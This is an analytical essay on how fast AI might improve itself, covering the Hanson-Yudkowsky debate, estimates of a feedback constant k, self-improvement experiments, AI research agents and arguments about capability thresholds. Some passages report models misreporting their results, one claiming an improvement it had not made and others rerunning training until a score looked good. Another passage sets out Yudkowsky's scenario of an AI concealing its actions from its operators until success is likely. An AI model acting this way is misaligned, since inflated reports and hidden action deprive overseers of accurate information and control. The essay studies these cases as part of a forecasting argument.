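*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects blog posts from late 2008 in which the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, argued about whether AI could improve itself very quickly. Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool. In his terms, one type of tool aids another if people use the first to improve the second. These links can form a cycle, as when A aids B, B aids C and C aids A. UberTool believes it has found an exceptionally good cycle and plans to keep its main improvements to itself until its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that the company had even a tiny chance.

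Hanson expects improvement to be fastest when cycles are short and their links are strong, which is when k is highest. If a tool directly helps to improve itself and passes on 90% of each gain, k is 0.9 and the final total is 10. If three tools form a cycle and each passes on 90% to the next, k for the full cycle is 0.9³, or about 0.73, and the total is only 3.7. Hanson thinks bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in human history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

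The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart's project, proposed in 1962, to use computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. Engelbart led a skilled team that worked on this for years. In 1968 they showed a thousand computer professionals hypertext, video conferencing and the first mouse seen in public. But the tools don't seem to have made the team radically more productive, even at improving its tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up.

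That is only one case, and a team that loses its money a few years after its first big success hasn't had long to grow. Hanson's more general explanation is that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few important ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. If so, the value of k depends on who is included. A team that supplies only a tenth of the ideas its tools need may have a very low k by itself, even if k is above 1 for the whole economy.

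In comments on these posts, Yudkowsky emphasized what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own next round. He thought that recursivity, together with the advantage that earlier wins give in later contests, explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. Hanson wasn't sure what recursivity meant and did not see why AI systems would build up a larger advantage than human toolmakers.

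Much depends on what the tools improve. Engelbart's tools helped people write and share documents but did not change the brains that designed the next tool. An AI system might improve the software it thinks with. This difference is a better answer to the point about recursivity than to the point about small insights, because an AI system would still have to find those insights. It could perhaps do so without an outside community if its owner ran thousands of copies of it.

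### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

The idea behind the debate goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than any person at all intellectual work could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. In the 2013 report, Yudkowsky asks how large the returns are when an AI system uses its gains in ability to improve itself further. The philosopher David Chalmers had earlier described a similar idea, the proportionality thesis, which says that an increase in a system's intelligence produces an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design, so that k, as used here, is exactly 1.

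Yudkowsky illustrates k with the first artificial chain reaction, in a pile of uranium and graphite bricks at the University of Chicago in December 1942. The physicist Enrico Fermi had calculated that the pile would become critical between its 56th and 57th layers, and he controlled it with rods that absorbed neutrons. As Fermi's team pulled out a rod in steps, the number of neutrons rose and levelled off each time. After the last step, it kept rising and doubled every two minutes until they shut the pile down 28 minutes later. The number had grown about 16,000-fold, through 14 doublings, with a k of only 1.0006.

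The growth was this slow because 0.6% of the neutrons came out late, from fission products that took time to break down. The neutrons that came out immediately had a k of 0.9946 and could not have sustained the reaction on their own. If their k had been 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. So k determines whether growth sustains itself, and the speed of that growth depends on how long each round takes. A round might be short for an AI system that only has to rewrite software, and long if somebody has to build a chip factory first.

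Yudkowsky describes three possibilities for AI. If k is below 1, effort brings rapidly diminishing returns. Suppose a system that puts w units of work into improving itself gets back the base-10 logarithm of w. A million units then return 6, and adding those 6 to the effort raises the return to only 6.000003. Millions of systems as able as the mathematician John von Neumann would then achieve little more than one such system, and employers would find people cheaper.

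If k is slightly above 1, AI behaves like the world economy, which has grown roughly exponentially for decades. Each AI system contributes only a tiny part of the total, and growth speeds up gradually as AI systems do more of the work. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson, who had predicted that the economy's doubling time would fall to between a month and a year.

If k is well above 1, the first system to pass the critical point pulls far ahead of everyone else. Yudkowsky argues that this would happen because an AI system could buy more hardware and rewrite its own algorithms, whereas people invented farming, science and computers but could never use the gains to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. He also thinks human evolution supports his argument, since brains did not need exponentially more selection to become much more capable.

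He does not offer fission as evidence about AI. Uranium can't work around a rod that absorbs its neutrons, but a capable agent would look for a way past an obstacle, for example by buying or stealing computing power. That is a good reason to doubt that k would simply fall as one kind of improvement ran out. It doesn't show how large k is, which the report leaves as an open problem.

### Evidence from chess and computer chips

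Ed Felten, a computer scientist, answered Good's argument in a 2018 post on the Princeton CITP blog. Felten argues that growth that feeds on itself isn't necessarily explosive, since a savings account that pays 1% interest also grows exponentially. Felten's other example is chess, where a player rated 100 Elo points above an opponent should win 64% of the time. For more than 30 years, chess programs' Elo ratings rose in a nearly straight line, while their computing power and the efficiency of their algorithms grew exponentially.

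If designing AI systems is like this, much more intelligent machines would be only slightly better at designing their successors. Felten's example is a machine whose intelligence grows at a rate proportional to the logarithm of its current intelligence. If it gained one unit a year at an intelligence of 10, it would gain only six a year at an intelligence of a million. Felten finds such diminishing returns very plausible for machine design but says nobody can know for sure.

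The straight line is partly due to the Elo scale, on which every 100 points multiply the odds of winning by about 1.8. The chess programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent grew exponentially. A better chess program also doesn't help anyone design the next one, so the comparison leaves out the step that matters most for k. Felten's example therefore shows that an intelligence explosion does not follow from Good's premise, but it is only weak evidence that k is below 1.

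Shulman's example in the interview with Patel is closer to a loop because AI systems run on computer chips. Over the period covered by one study, the computing power a dollar buys rose about a million-fold, while the labour needed to sustain that progress rose 18-fold. A million-fold rise is about 20 doublings and an 18-fold rise is about 4.2, so each doubling of labour went with nearly five doublings of computing power. If AI systems did all the research, and doubling the computing power doubled the number of AI researchers, k would be about 4.8.

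Shulman notes that the ratio has probably fallen as chips approach physical limits, and that any other input the research needs would eventually become a bottleneck. The second qualification is more serious, because past engineers also had more factories, instruments and money each year, and a calculation based only on labour wrongly attributes the resulting gains to the engineers. Shulman expects the loop to start with software, partly because a better program can run at once on every existing chip, while a better chip design helps only with chips made later.

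The loop would also have to start well before AI matches people at everything. Shulman says a fax machine that makes researchers 0.1% more productive won't start an explosion, but AI that makes them 50% or 100% more productive might. If software progress then doubled effective computing power every four months instead of every eight, the next models would arrive sooner and add more to researchers' productivity.

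Naam uses current data in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* and reaches a very different answer. By his estimate, the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. If k measures that strength, then k is now between 0.1 and 0.2, and feedback adds only 11% to 25% to each improvement. Shulman's ratio is at least 24 times as high. Both estimates are indirect, and the gap between them shows how uncertain k is.

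### Early experiments with models as toolmakers

Programs that improve their own methods are older than language models. In the early 1980s, EURISKO could rewrite its own problem-solving rules. But Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, note that it relied heavily on its user to interpret the results and remove unproductive rules.

In *Large Language Models as Tool Makers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2023), one model wrote tools for another. The first model received three solved examples of a type of problem, wrote a short program to solve all problems of that type, and tested it on three more examples. The table shows how often two OpenAI models produced a working tool, and how much GPT-4's tools helped the weaker GPT-3.5.

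| Type of problem | Working tools by GPT-3.5 | Working tools by GPT-4 | GPT-3.5's accuracy without a tool | GPT-3.5's accuracy with GPT-4's tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical deduction | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 66.4% | 79.7% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 61.6% | 99.6% |
| Scheduling meetings | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 18.9% | 100% |
| Closing brackets | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 20.4% | 92.2% |
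| Sorting words | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 59.2% | 98.3% |
| Finding a number from its remainders | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0% | 100% |

On the harder problems, making a tool took more ability than using one. GPT-3.5 scheduled every meeting correctly with GPT-4's program but never wrote such a program itself, mainly because its tools tended to work only on the examples it had seen. Ada, a much smaller and older model, got no meetings right even with GPT-4's tool. GPT-4 also benefited from its own tools on some tasks, and its accuracy on scheduling meetings rose from 55.6% to 100%.

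These results measure how much a strong model's tools help their users, but not k, because the tools don't help the model make better tools. A program that schedules meetings, for example, doesn't help GPT-4 write better programs.

In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) wrote a short program, the improver, that uses a language model to propose several improved versions of a piece of code and keeps the one with the highest score. They then ran the improver on its own code. They scored each version of the improver by how well it improved solutions to a separate problem, in which a program has to find a hidden pattern in strings of ten binary digits when some of the examples are wrong.

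With GPT-4, average scores rose over one to three rounds of self-improvement. One improved version also did better than the original on five kinds of problem it had not been built for. Its score rose from 21.2% to 75.1% on one logic puzzle, but only from 20.6% to 22.1% on another task. GPT-4 often came up with search strategies that researchers published only after its training data ended.

Weaker models did not benefit. In 25 runs with GPT-3.5, only 12% improved the score by 3% or more, and the average score fell. Many of its ideas were reasonable, but it carried them out badly. Some of its changes did little harm to short solutions but broke the improver's own longer code. Performance declined more gradually with Mixtral, an open model, partly because most of its changes were small and harmless. The same loop helped a strong model and harmed weaker ones, as one would expect if there is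 a break-even ability for self-improvement. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment with a similar result. Letting a model design its own improvement process worked better than other methods for a strong model but worse for a medium one.

STOP comes closest of these early experiments to measuring k, since one could in principle divide each round's gain by the previous round's. But it had only five runs with GPT-4 and a few rounds, and its score could not exceed 100%, so the gains had to shrink eventually. The language model also never changed, so any ratio would describe the scaffold for one task and not an AI system that improves itself as a whole.

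### AI systems as AI researchers

AI agents now make useful improvements to the training of other models when a program can score each attempt. *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, a LessWrong post, describes an agent that tried about 700 changes to a training program in two days. About 20 of them helped, and together they made training about 11% faster. Hanson thought only a large community could supply small insights like these. A public competition to train a small language model quickly has cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes over 77 records since May 2024, but only four of the recent improvements are labeled as AI-assisted.

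*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test by Epoch AI. Each of two models had to invent a new method for the later stages of training, with 3,000 hours of computing on advanced chips and no internet access. The researchers compared the results with a recently published human method that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but its method made training slower, and adjusting for that lowered the figure to 15%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 produced no improvement, although it claimed one in its write-up.

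Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until one happened to score well. People therefore had to check everything, which makes such research less useful to the next round. Neither of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, matched the human method, even though it was probably in their training data.

The 15% figure compares an AI system's invention with a human one, so it doesn't mean that k is 0.15. To find k, researchers would have to train a new model with Sol's method and measure how much more that model could invent. The result also depends on a single human method, and a different one might have been much easier or harder to match.

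In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on work that no program can score. For each of two unpublished papers, they gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research question, six days, $3,000 for use of the model and further money for experiments. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would a submission to a leading conference, and scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

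The agents did all the engineering without help. They also proposed research directions much like the human researchers' but dropped them after tests on small or artificial data sets. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the money for the model unspent. When automated reviews pointed out weaknesses, they added caveats instead of changing the design. A repeat of one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software failed in nearly all the same ways.

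Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Even a perfect version of this test would not produce a value of k, because it would measure the quality of finished papers, not their effect on later AI systems. A rejected paper doesn't imply that k is zero, because an agent that does all the engineering could still speed up the researchers who supply the judgment.

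Agents have done better at research with a clear target. Kirgis and colleagues cite several projects in which agents beat human experts at improving a fixed score on problems that researchers had already defined, including one on training a stronger model with supervision from a weaker one. These results cannot show how strong the self-improvement loop is, because a better score on one task doesn't show how much more the resulting system could contribute to research.

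### What measuring k would take

To measure k, researchers would have to know how much of a new model's improvement came from the model before it. Suppose a company's models improve by 10 points in one year, on some agreed scale, and by 14 the next year, when the company uses the first year's model in its research. Then k is 0.4 if AI caused all of the extra 4 points, but only 0.1 if a larger training budget accounts for 3 of them. As METR (2026) points out, to credit progress to AI, researchers must separately estimate what human research and computing power contributed, and they can do so only after the new model exists.

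Companies can more easily measure how much AI helps their researchers. OpenAI asked its own researchers what they would trade to keep coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If a team's output is proportional to its size, by this estimate 60 people with agents produce as much as 100 without, a gain of 67% per person. That is within the range where Shulman expects the loop to become important. But people can misjudge how much AI helps them, as the programmers in METR's 2025 trial did, and the survey didn't measure how much the extra work improves the next model.

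AI systems have also reportedly trained other models. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* describes one that worked from fairly vague instructions, and Kirgis and colleagues note that OpenAI said this saved its researchers several weeks. That saving is progress towards a self-improvement loop, but a system that trains a smaller model has not yet produced a better version of itself.

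An experiment that changed only the scaffold would be easier to interpret. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues have proposed one but not run it. It would keep the model fixed, add one capability at a time to the scaffold, and measure both the gain from each round of revision and the number of tasks the agent can solve at least once in many attempts. If that number kept growing and the gains per round did not shrink, the results would be evidence that k can stay close to 1 without any change to the model, at least until the agent reaches the model's own limit.

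## The argument that AI will cross a threshold, and the objections to it

Even if AI systems never sustain their own improvement, a comparison between humans and chimpanzees gives another reason to expect a sudden change. Yudkowsky and Soares make this comparison on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies. With a step about tools added, the argument has five premises:

1. Human and chimpanzee brains differ mainly in size.
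2. Humans have achieved enormously more than chimpanzees.
3. The payoff from intelligence therefore rises sharply somewhere between the two.
4. AI systems that keep improving will pass through a similar range.
5. They will find the world already full of tools, so the payoff can follow quickly.

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that human and chimpanzee brains both have a visual cortex, an amygdala and a hippocampus, and that humans have no extra "engineering" module that would explain how they reached the Moon. Some of the wiring differs, and the human prefrontal cortex is more developed, but the main difference is that the human brain is three or four times as large. Brains in the human line grew gradually, yet a vast gap in ability opened up quickly by evolution's standards. They write that if this happened with humans, it can probably happen with AI.

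They don't claim to know what made the difference. It might have been communication, abstract thought, something nobody has considered, or a mixture of abilities that all had to be good enough at once. So they can't tell how close AI is to a similar point. A model three or four times as large as today's might be enough, or it might take a new design and a decade of research.

They also concede that language and science, which transformed human life, may not act as thresholds for AI, because AI systems knew something about both from the start. And they concede that their wider conclusion, that superhuman AI would kill everyone, doesn't depend on a threshold. It depends on AI getting better at predicting and steering the world until it surpasses people, whether that takes months or decades. A threshold matters to them because it would leave less time to react. *Foom & Doom 1* describes a much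 more extreme scenario, in which a small team's system goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months, using very little computing power.

### Brain size and model size

The description of the brain is anatomically fair, but it gives little indication of where a threshold for AI would be. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies puts GPT-2 at about 1.5 billion parameters and cites an unofficial estimate of 1.8 trillion for GPT-4, released four years later. That is a 1,200-fold increase, or more than six triplings, at a rate of about one every seven months. None of those triplings produced a difference between models as sharp as the one between humans and chimpanzees. There could still be a threshold further on, but model size alone doesn't show where it would be.

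AI Impacts adds that if larger computers brought outsized gains, developers would already be using very large ones by the time their systems reached any given level of ability, because they would be unlikely to leave such a cost-effective improvement until last.

A small anatomical difference can also accompany a large difference in particular skills. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a post that examines the chimpanzee argument, says chimpanzees have fairly good general abilities, such as memory, and fairly good social skills, such as reading emotions, but lack the skills that support culture, including language, imitation and teaching. No animal other than humans has even a simple language, although parrots can pronounce words.

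### What evolution selected for

The best-known objection comes from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. He argues that natural selection did not select chimpanzees for their ability to design technology, do science or build up culture. Simple changes might have made them much better at all three, but selection was unlikely to produce those changes. But AI developers are trying to make each system useful, so Christiano expects usefulness to rise much more steadily.

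Natural selection also doesn't favor a trait because it will be useful later, so the first copiers in Boyd and Richerson's model die out. A company, however, can invest in a system that loses money for years.

AI Impacts takes the objection further, arguing that breeding animals for human-like success would probably produce some with chimpanzee-sized brains that were like humans but somewhat less capable. The payoff curve would then rise more gradually. The group also questions whether humans outdid earlier hominids by an unusual margin in what evolution selects for, the ability to prosper physically and socially in the short term. The size of the gap therefore depends on whether the payoff, V, measures surviving offspring or achievements such as reaching the Moon.

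In an online debate (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky replied that chimpanzees achieve little because their abilities are not general. Building a nuclear power station takes physics, chemistry and metallurgy, and no animal evolved to do any of them. Yet selection for chipping handaxes and outwitting other people produced a brain that could do them all, with fairly few genetic changes. He concluded that some small changes to a mind must bring many abilities at once, whatever the selection was for. He called Christiano's objection an argument from ignorance, because it shows that AI might develop differently from humans but not that it will develop smoothly.

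That reply is right about what is possible, but events since 2021 favour Christiano on one point. He expected the AI equivalent of a chimpanzee to be far more useful than a chimpanzee, and models that still fail at many ordinary tasks already answer customers' questions and write software. AI became useful before it matched people. Yudkowsky had allowed for some of this when he described GPT-3 as having a shallow kind of generality that came from memorising patterns in huge amounts of text. If a deeper kind exists, the success of today's models doesn't rule out another steep rise in usefulness.

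*Continuing the takeoffs debate* questions whether evolution overlooked something simple. It offers three explanations for why chimpanzees lack advanced culture and gives a rough probability that each is the most important.

| Why chimpanzees lack advanced culture | Probability | What it suggests about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Culture is of little use without better general and social skills | 40% | The payoff could rise abruptly once those skills are good enough |
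| Selection did not directly favour cultural skills | 45% | Christiano may be right, since developers can aim for what evolution missed |
| Cultural skills are too complex to evolve without those other skills | 15% | Important abilities could arrive quickly once others are in place |

The post supports the 40% figure with work by Lewis and Laland on how accurately skills pass from one individual to the next. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p, the skill survives about 1/(1 − p) copying attempts, which is 10 at an accuracy of 90%, 20 at 95% and 100 at 99%. A modest improvement in memory or attention could therefore make culture much more valuable. The curve has no point where it suddenly turns steep, so it supports a fast rise more than a narrow threshold.

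Together, the probabilities give slightly more weight to explanations that favour an abrupt change than to Christiano's. They are guesses, and the post describes the exercise as only a small reason to expect a very fast change.

The post is more sceptical that AI developers will avoid evolution's oversights. It gives a 30% chance that people will continually pursue every simple change that would make AI much more capable. For example, researchers largely dismissed neural networks after Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons*. A neglected idea can cause a larger jump when someone takes it up later. If its benefit is proportional to computing power, finding it when computers are 1,000 times as powerful brings 1,000 times the gain. But if more computing power can make up for the missing idea, its later discovery will cause a smaller jump.

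### Culture as the cause of the jump

A "sharp left turn" is a sudden leap in an AI system's abilities that outpaces safety methods. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, accepts that human progress took off suddenly but attributes this to a bottleneck that AI training doesn't have. Most animals learn throughout their lives, but nearly everything they learn is lost when they die. Only genes pass from one generation to the next, and they change slowly.

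Pope estimates how much learning was wasted. If a brain adjusts itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion adjustments in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Even if culture preserves only one part in 10,000 of what each generation learns, it changes about 100,000 times as fast as genes do. Individual brains could therefore improve smoothly for millions of years with little effect, until people began to pass on what they knew.

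AI developers have no comparable reserve. They train each new model from scratch, but each leading model uses much more computing power than the one before. If every model uses ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together used only about 11% as much as the newest one, so reusing their training perfectly would add only about 11%. If each model used only twice as much, perfect reuse would at most double the total, which is still far below a 100,000-fold increase.

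This explanation fits the evidence that copying others, more than individual problem-solving, made large brains worth having. It keeps the human threshold but attributes it to the growth of T rather than to the brain.

The weakest part of Pope's case is the claim that AI training wastes so little. A model usually loses what it works out during a job when the job ends, unless somebody saves it or uses it in training. Yudkowsky and Soares name long-term memory and continual learning as possible missing pieces, and say something might "click" once developers supply them. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports a July test, based on a complex board game, that suggests AI struggles to learn from experience. Fixing this would be the closest parallel to the start of human culture, but the gain would probably be smaller because a model already keeps what it learned in training, whereas young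 animals start with little more than their genes.

Pope also accepts that AI could take off quickly in other ways. AI systems might contribute more to AI research than people do, or they might gather their own training data, for example by running a fast cycle of biological experiments. Pope doesn't expect either to bring as large a relative jump as culture did, and thinks people could study both in existing systems first.

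If culture explains the human jump, the premise about tools gives the argument less support. Early humans inherited almost nothing, and their gains rose steeply as the stock of tools grew. AI models began with centuries of human writing, so even weak ones gained something from it. If a weak system already gets 30 units of benefit from the tool stock and a strong one gets 100, the remaining rise is 70 rather than 100. A sudden rise could still come from the part of the stock that current systems cannot yet use, such as laboratories, factories and large organisations.

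### Whether investment smooths the payoff

AI Impacts has an objection that would apply even if the payoff curve were very steep. Suppose today's guns fire bullets at 100 metres a second, and guns would become a hundred times as useful once their bullets passed 500. A manufacturer that can charge a hundred times as much for the faster gun will spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to make it. The buyer then pays far more for a far better gun, and the manufacturer spends almost all of what it earns, so neither gains much overall, although bullet speed may have jumped.

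Nuclear weapons seem to fit this pattern. They brought a huge jump in explosive power per kilogram, but it isn't obvious that destruction per dollar jumped too. AI Impacts describes the argument as theoretical and doesn't know how well the evidence supports it.

It works only if investors can foresee the payoff and roughly what it takes to reach it. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that nobody knows where the threshold is, investors can't spend the right amount in advance. Software also costs a lot to develop but little to copy. If rivals soon offer similar systems, competition pushes prices down towards the cost of running them, and users keep most of the gain.

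When the payoff is control over resources, the balance of power can also shift abruptly even if investment has smoothed profits. An army facing the new guns meets bullets five times as fast, however much the enemy paid for them. Likewise, an AI system that acted against its developers' wishes would not have to repay what they had spent on it.

AI Impacts also argues from the history of technology, in which it has verified only about five cases where one advance was worth more than ten years of earlier progress. It sees no strong reason to expect such a jump in AI. Copying can enlarge a jump that something else has caused, but it is unlikely to cause one. Many people expect a jump in AI because a company can copy a system as soon as it exists. The same is true of a music player, yet a new one is usually only slightly better than the one it replaces.

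### Overtaking people and almost succeeding

A threshold might also come from competition with people. An employer could pay little for an AI system slightly worse than a human worker but a full salary for one slightly better. AI Impacts replies that people differ widely in skill and that the gap between a person and a machine differs from task to task, so there is no single level at which AI overtakes humans.

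How much this smooths the payoff depends on how fast AI improves. Suppose 1,000 translators have skills spread evenly from 50 to 150 on some scale. A system that starts at 50 and gains 10 points a year overtakes 100 of them each year for ten years, while one that gains 100 points a year overtakes them all in one year. The curve of V against c is equally gradual in both cases, but the second would feel sudden to the translators.

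In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky gives a different kind of example, in which almost succeeding earns almost nothing. The first AlphaFold program predicted the shapes of proteins, but only AlphaFold 2 was good enough to start replacing other ways of finding them. Like the digital camera, it had to outperform methods already in use. In another of his examples, the Wright brothers' earlier prototypes did not fly 80% as well as their first aeroplane.

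His most worrying example is an AI system that wants to act without its operators' knowledge. If it could hide only 95% of what it was doing, it would expect them to catch it and would do nothing. If being discovered were 99 times as bad for it as succeeding would be good, it would act only when its chance of success was above 99%. Its operators would see good behaviour when that chance was 98%, and perhaps a disaster when it reached 99.5%. This requires a system that has goals of its own and judges its chances accurately. A system that overestimated its chances would try too early and give people a warning.

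The benefits of greater intelligence might instead level off soon after AI passes people. The economics newsletter Noahpinion quotes a conjecture by François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of machine intelligence. He compares raising intelligence to making a ball rounder, not a tower taller, because each improvement matters less as the ball approaches a perfect sphere. The comparison may hold for the chance of getting a single decision right, but in a long task even small improvements near the limit can help a lot, as the formula for such tasks showed.

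### What thought cannot do alone

An AI system with every tool could still have to wait for results. Amodei lists five limits on what intelligence can achieve, including the speed at which cells grow and machines run. Some fields also lack data; particle physicists, for example, have more theories than their accelerators can test. Laws and habits slow the adoption of things that already work, and physical laws set absolute limits, such as the minimum energy needed to erase a piece of information.

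The remaining limit is that some systems are too chaotic to predict, so extra intelligence would help very little with them. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, for example, measurements 1,000 times as precise would extend the forecast by only ten days, and measurements a million times as precise would extend it by 20.

Amodei thinks the return to intelligence could still be high in biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new way to measure or alter living things, accounts for more than half of all progress in the field. With many more talented researchers, he thinks, such discoveries could come at least ten times as often. Scientists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, a method of editing genes, but took another 25 years to see how to use it. Hindsight probably makes some of these delays look more avoidable than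 they were, but CRISPR is a fair example of knowledge that went unused until somebody saw its value.

In Jones's model, the number of tasks AI can do limits the benefit of being very good at them. The table starts from the same assumptions as before, with machines taking a third of research spending and bottlenecks of typical strength. It shows how fast research could become if machines were infinitely productive at every task they did.

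| Share of people's research tasks that AI takes over | Maximum speed of research, compared with today |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 75% | 36 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

To make research ten times as fast, AI would have to take over slightly more than half of the tasks that people now do. If it took over fewer, no amount of intelligence would be enough. If it took over 60% of them, machines would have to become about 100 times as productive, and at 80% only about ten times. If the tasks AI can't do are physical, a cleverer model may add little until someone builds better robots or laboratories. Jones expects much larger gains in pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, than in drug development or particle physics.

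In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that the main limits on AI's effects are social. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the world over decades. According to Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, they separate invention, innovation and diffusion. Training a new language model is invention, building a legal research program with it is innovation, and persuading law firms to adopt the program is diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor expect diffusion to lag decades behind technical ability where mistakes are dangerous, because organisations and regulators change slowly.

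The history of the internet supports their view. In slides for a World Bank event, Narayanan notes that most knowledge work now passes through the internet, which would once have sounded absurd as a prediction. The change took a few decades and had a small effect on productivity.

These examples all concern technologies that people had to choose to use. A law firm can wait ten years before buying an AI product, but an AI system that breaks into computers, as the newest models did in the simulated company network, doesn't need anyone to adopt it. Slow diffusion is therefore a good reason to expect gradual economic benefits, but a much weaker reason to expect gradual growth in what an AI system could do against people's wishes.

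### Ways around the limits

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that even very intelligent minds must sometimes wait. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, they describe a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours on horseback. A car ten times as fast cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the shopping still takes an hour, so the whole trip is only 2.5 times as fast. Jones's model has the same kind of bottleneck.

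They reply that an intelligent agent would try to shorten the remaining hour. It could find the answer in existing data, look for a faster test, run many tests at once even if each was less reliable, or build new equipment. Instead of ordering many drugs separately, it might order one bacterium that carried the genes to make them all. Sometimes it could skip the test by preparing for every likely result. They say engineers did this with the Global Positioning System satellites, which carried one clock setting based on Einstein's theory and one without it.

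The best reply to the premise's critics is that T does not stay fixed. Each time an agent improves a tool that was limiting it, the return to its intelligence rises again. Amodei largely agrees. He expects other factors to severely limit what intelligence can achieve at first, and AI to find more and more ways around them over time, although some limits will never disappear.

The historical evidence for large savings is mixed. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the Human Genome Project, which scientists expected to take 15 years and cost $3 billion. It finished two years early and $300 million under budget. Better methods and equipment let researchers map most of the genome in the final two years, but the project still took 13 years because they had to develop those tools first.

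They also point out that Einstein's theory of general relativity correctly explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit before astronomers tested it during the eclipse of 1919. A good reasoner could have accepted the theory without waiting. Such reasoning works when the decisive data already exist, but it helps much less with a new drug, whose side effects nobody has yet observed.

In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky uses the limits to argue for a threshold. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day is worth little if approval takes most of the time. He therefore expects AI to have little effect on the economy until a system can get around the bureaucracy, and then a very large effect at once. The argument is coherent, but it requires AI to overcome many obstacles at about the same level of ability. Regulators, factories, clinical trials and public trust are different problems, and if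 AI overcomes them one at a time, the returns will rise in steps.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* makes a simpler reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. It argues that the effects of AI may be gradual at first, but that this does not make AI like earlier technologies. Slow adoption today is compatible with both views, so it is poor evidence about what happens once AI can do much of the adopting itself.

### What the 2026 capability scores show

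Epoch AI's capability index is one of the longest records of AI progress on a single scale, so it is a good place to look for a jump. Epoch AI finds that the best score rose by about 14 points a year, in almost a straight line, from September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. The best score was 136.6 then, for OpenAI's o1-mini, and reached 162.5 in June 2026, for Claude Fable 5. Models that don't reason at length before answering improved by only 6 points a year.

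Epoch AI estimates that progress on the index had already become 90% faster in April 2024, and that METR's time horizons began to grow 40% faster that October. Both changes were increases in the rate of improvement rather than sudden jumps in ability.

The score rose faster than the trend in late 2026. Globaia, a website that charts the index, lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 in November. A straight line through Epoch AI's earlier scores would have reached about 168, so the model was roughly five months ahead of the trend. AI Impacts calls a jump "large" only if it is more than ten years ahead. Part of the rise came from models released between June and November, and the scores are uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% range for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159 to 166, and it recalculates the whole scale as new results come in, which can move old scores by a few points. Globaia raises the question of whether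 November was a one-off or the start of a steeper climb, which can't be answered from one model.

The index is therefore evidence against a large jump in capability so far, but it can't show whether the payoff has jumped. It combines results from more than three dozen benchmarks, so a model could gain one decisive ability without its overall score rising much. Epoch AI designed the scale so that equal gains would be equally impressive, but they needn't be equally valuable. Narayanan and Kapoor add that benchmarks measure progress in AI methods and predict economic effects poorly.

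Progress looks less smooth on the Remote Labor Index, a test closer to paid work. It gives models real freelance projects and counts a project only if a client would accept the result. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the new model scored 41.3%, while three others scored between 17.9% and 21.3%. The new model's lead was much smaller on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, where it scored 74.2% and the same three scored between 57.2% and 67.7%.

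All-or-nothing scoring probably explains some of the difference, but the scoring matches the payoff here, because a client has little use for a project that is nearly acceptable. Four models are too few to show how narrow the steep part of the curve is.
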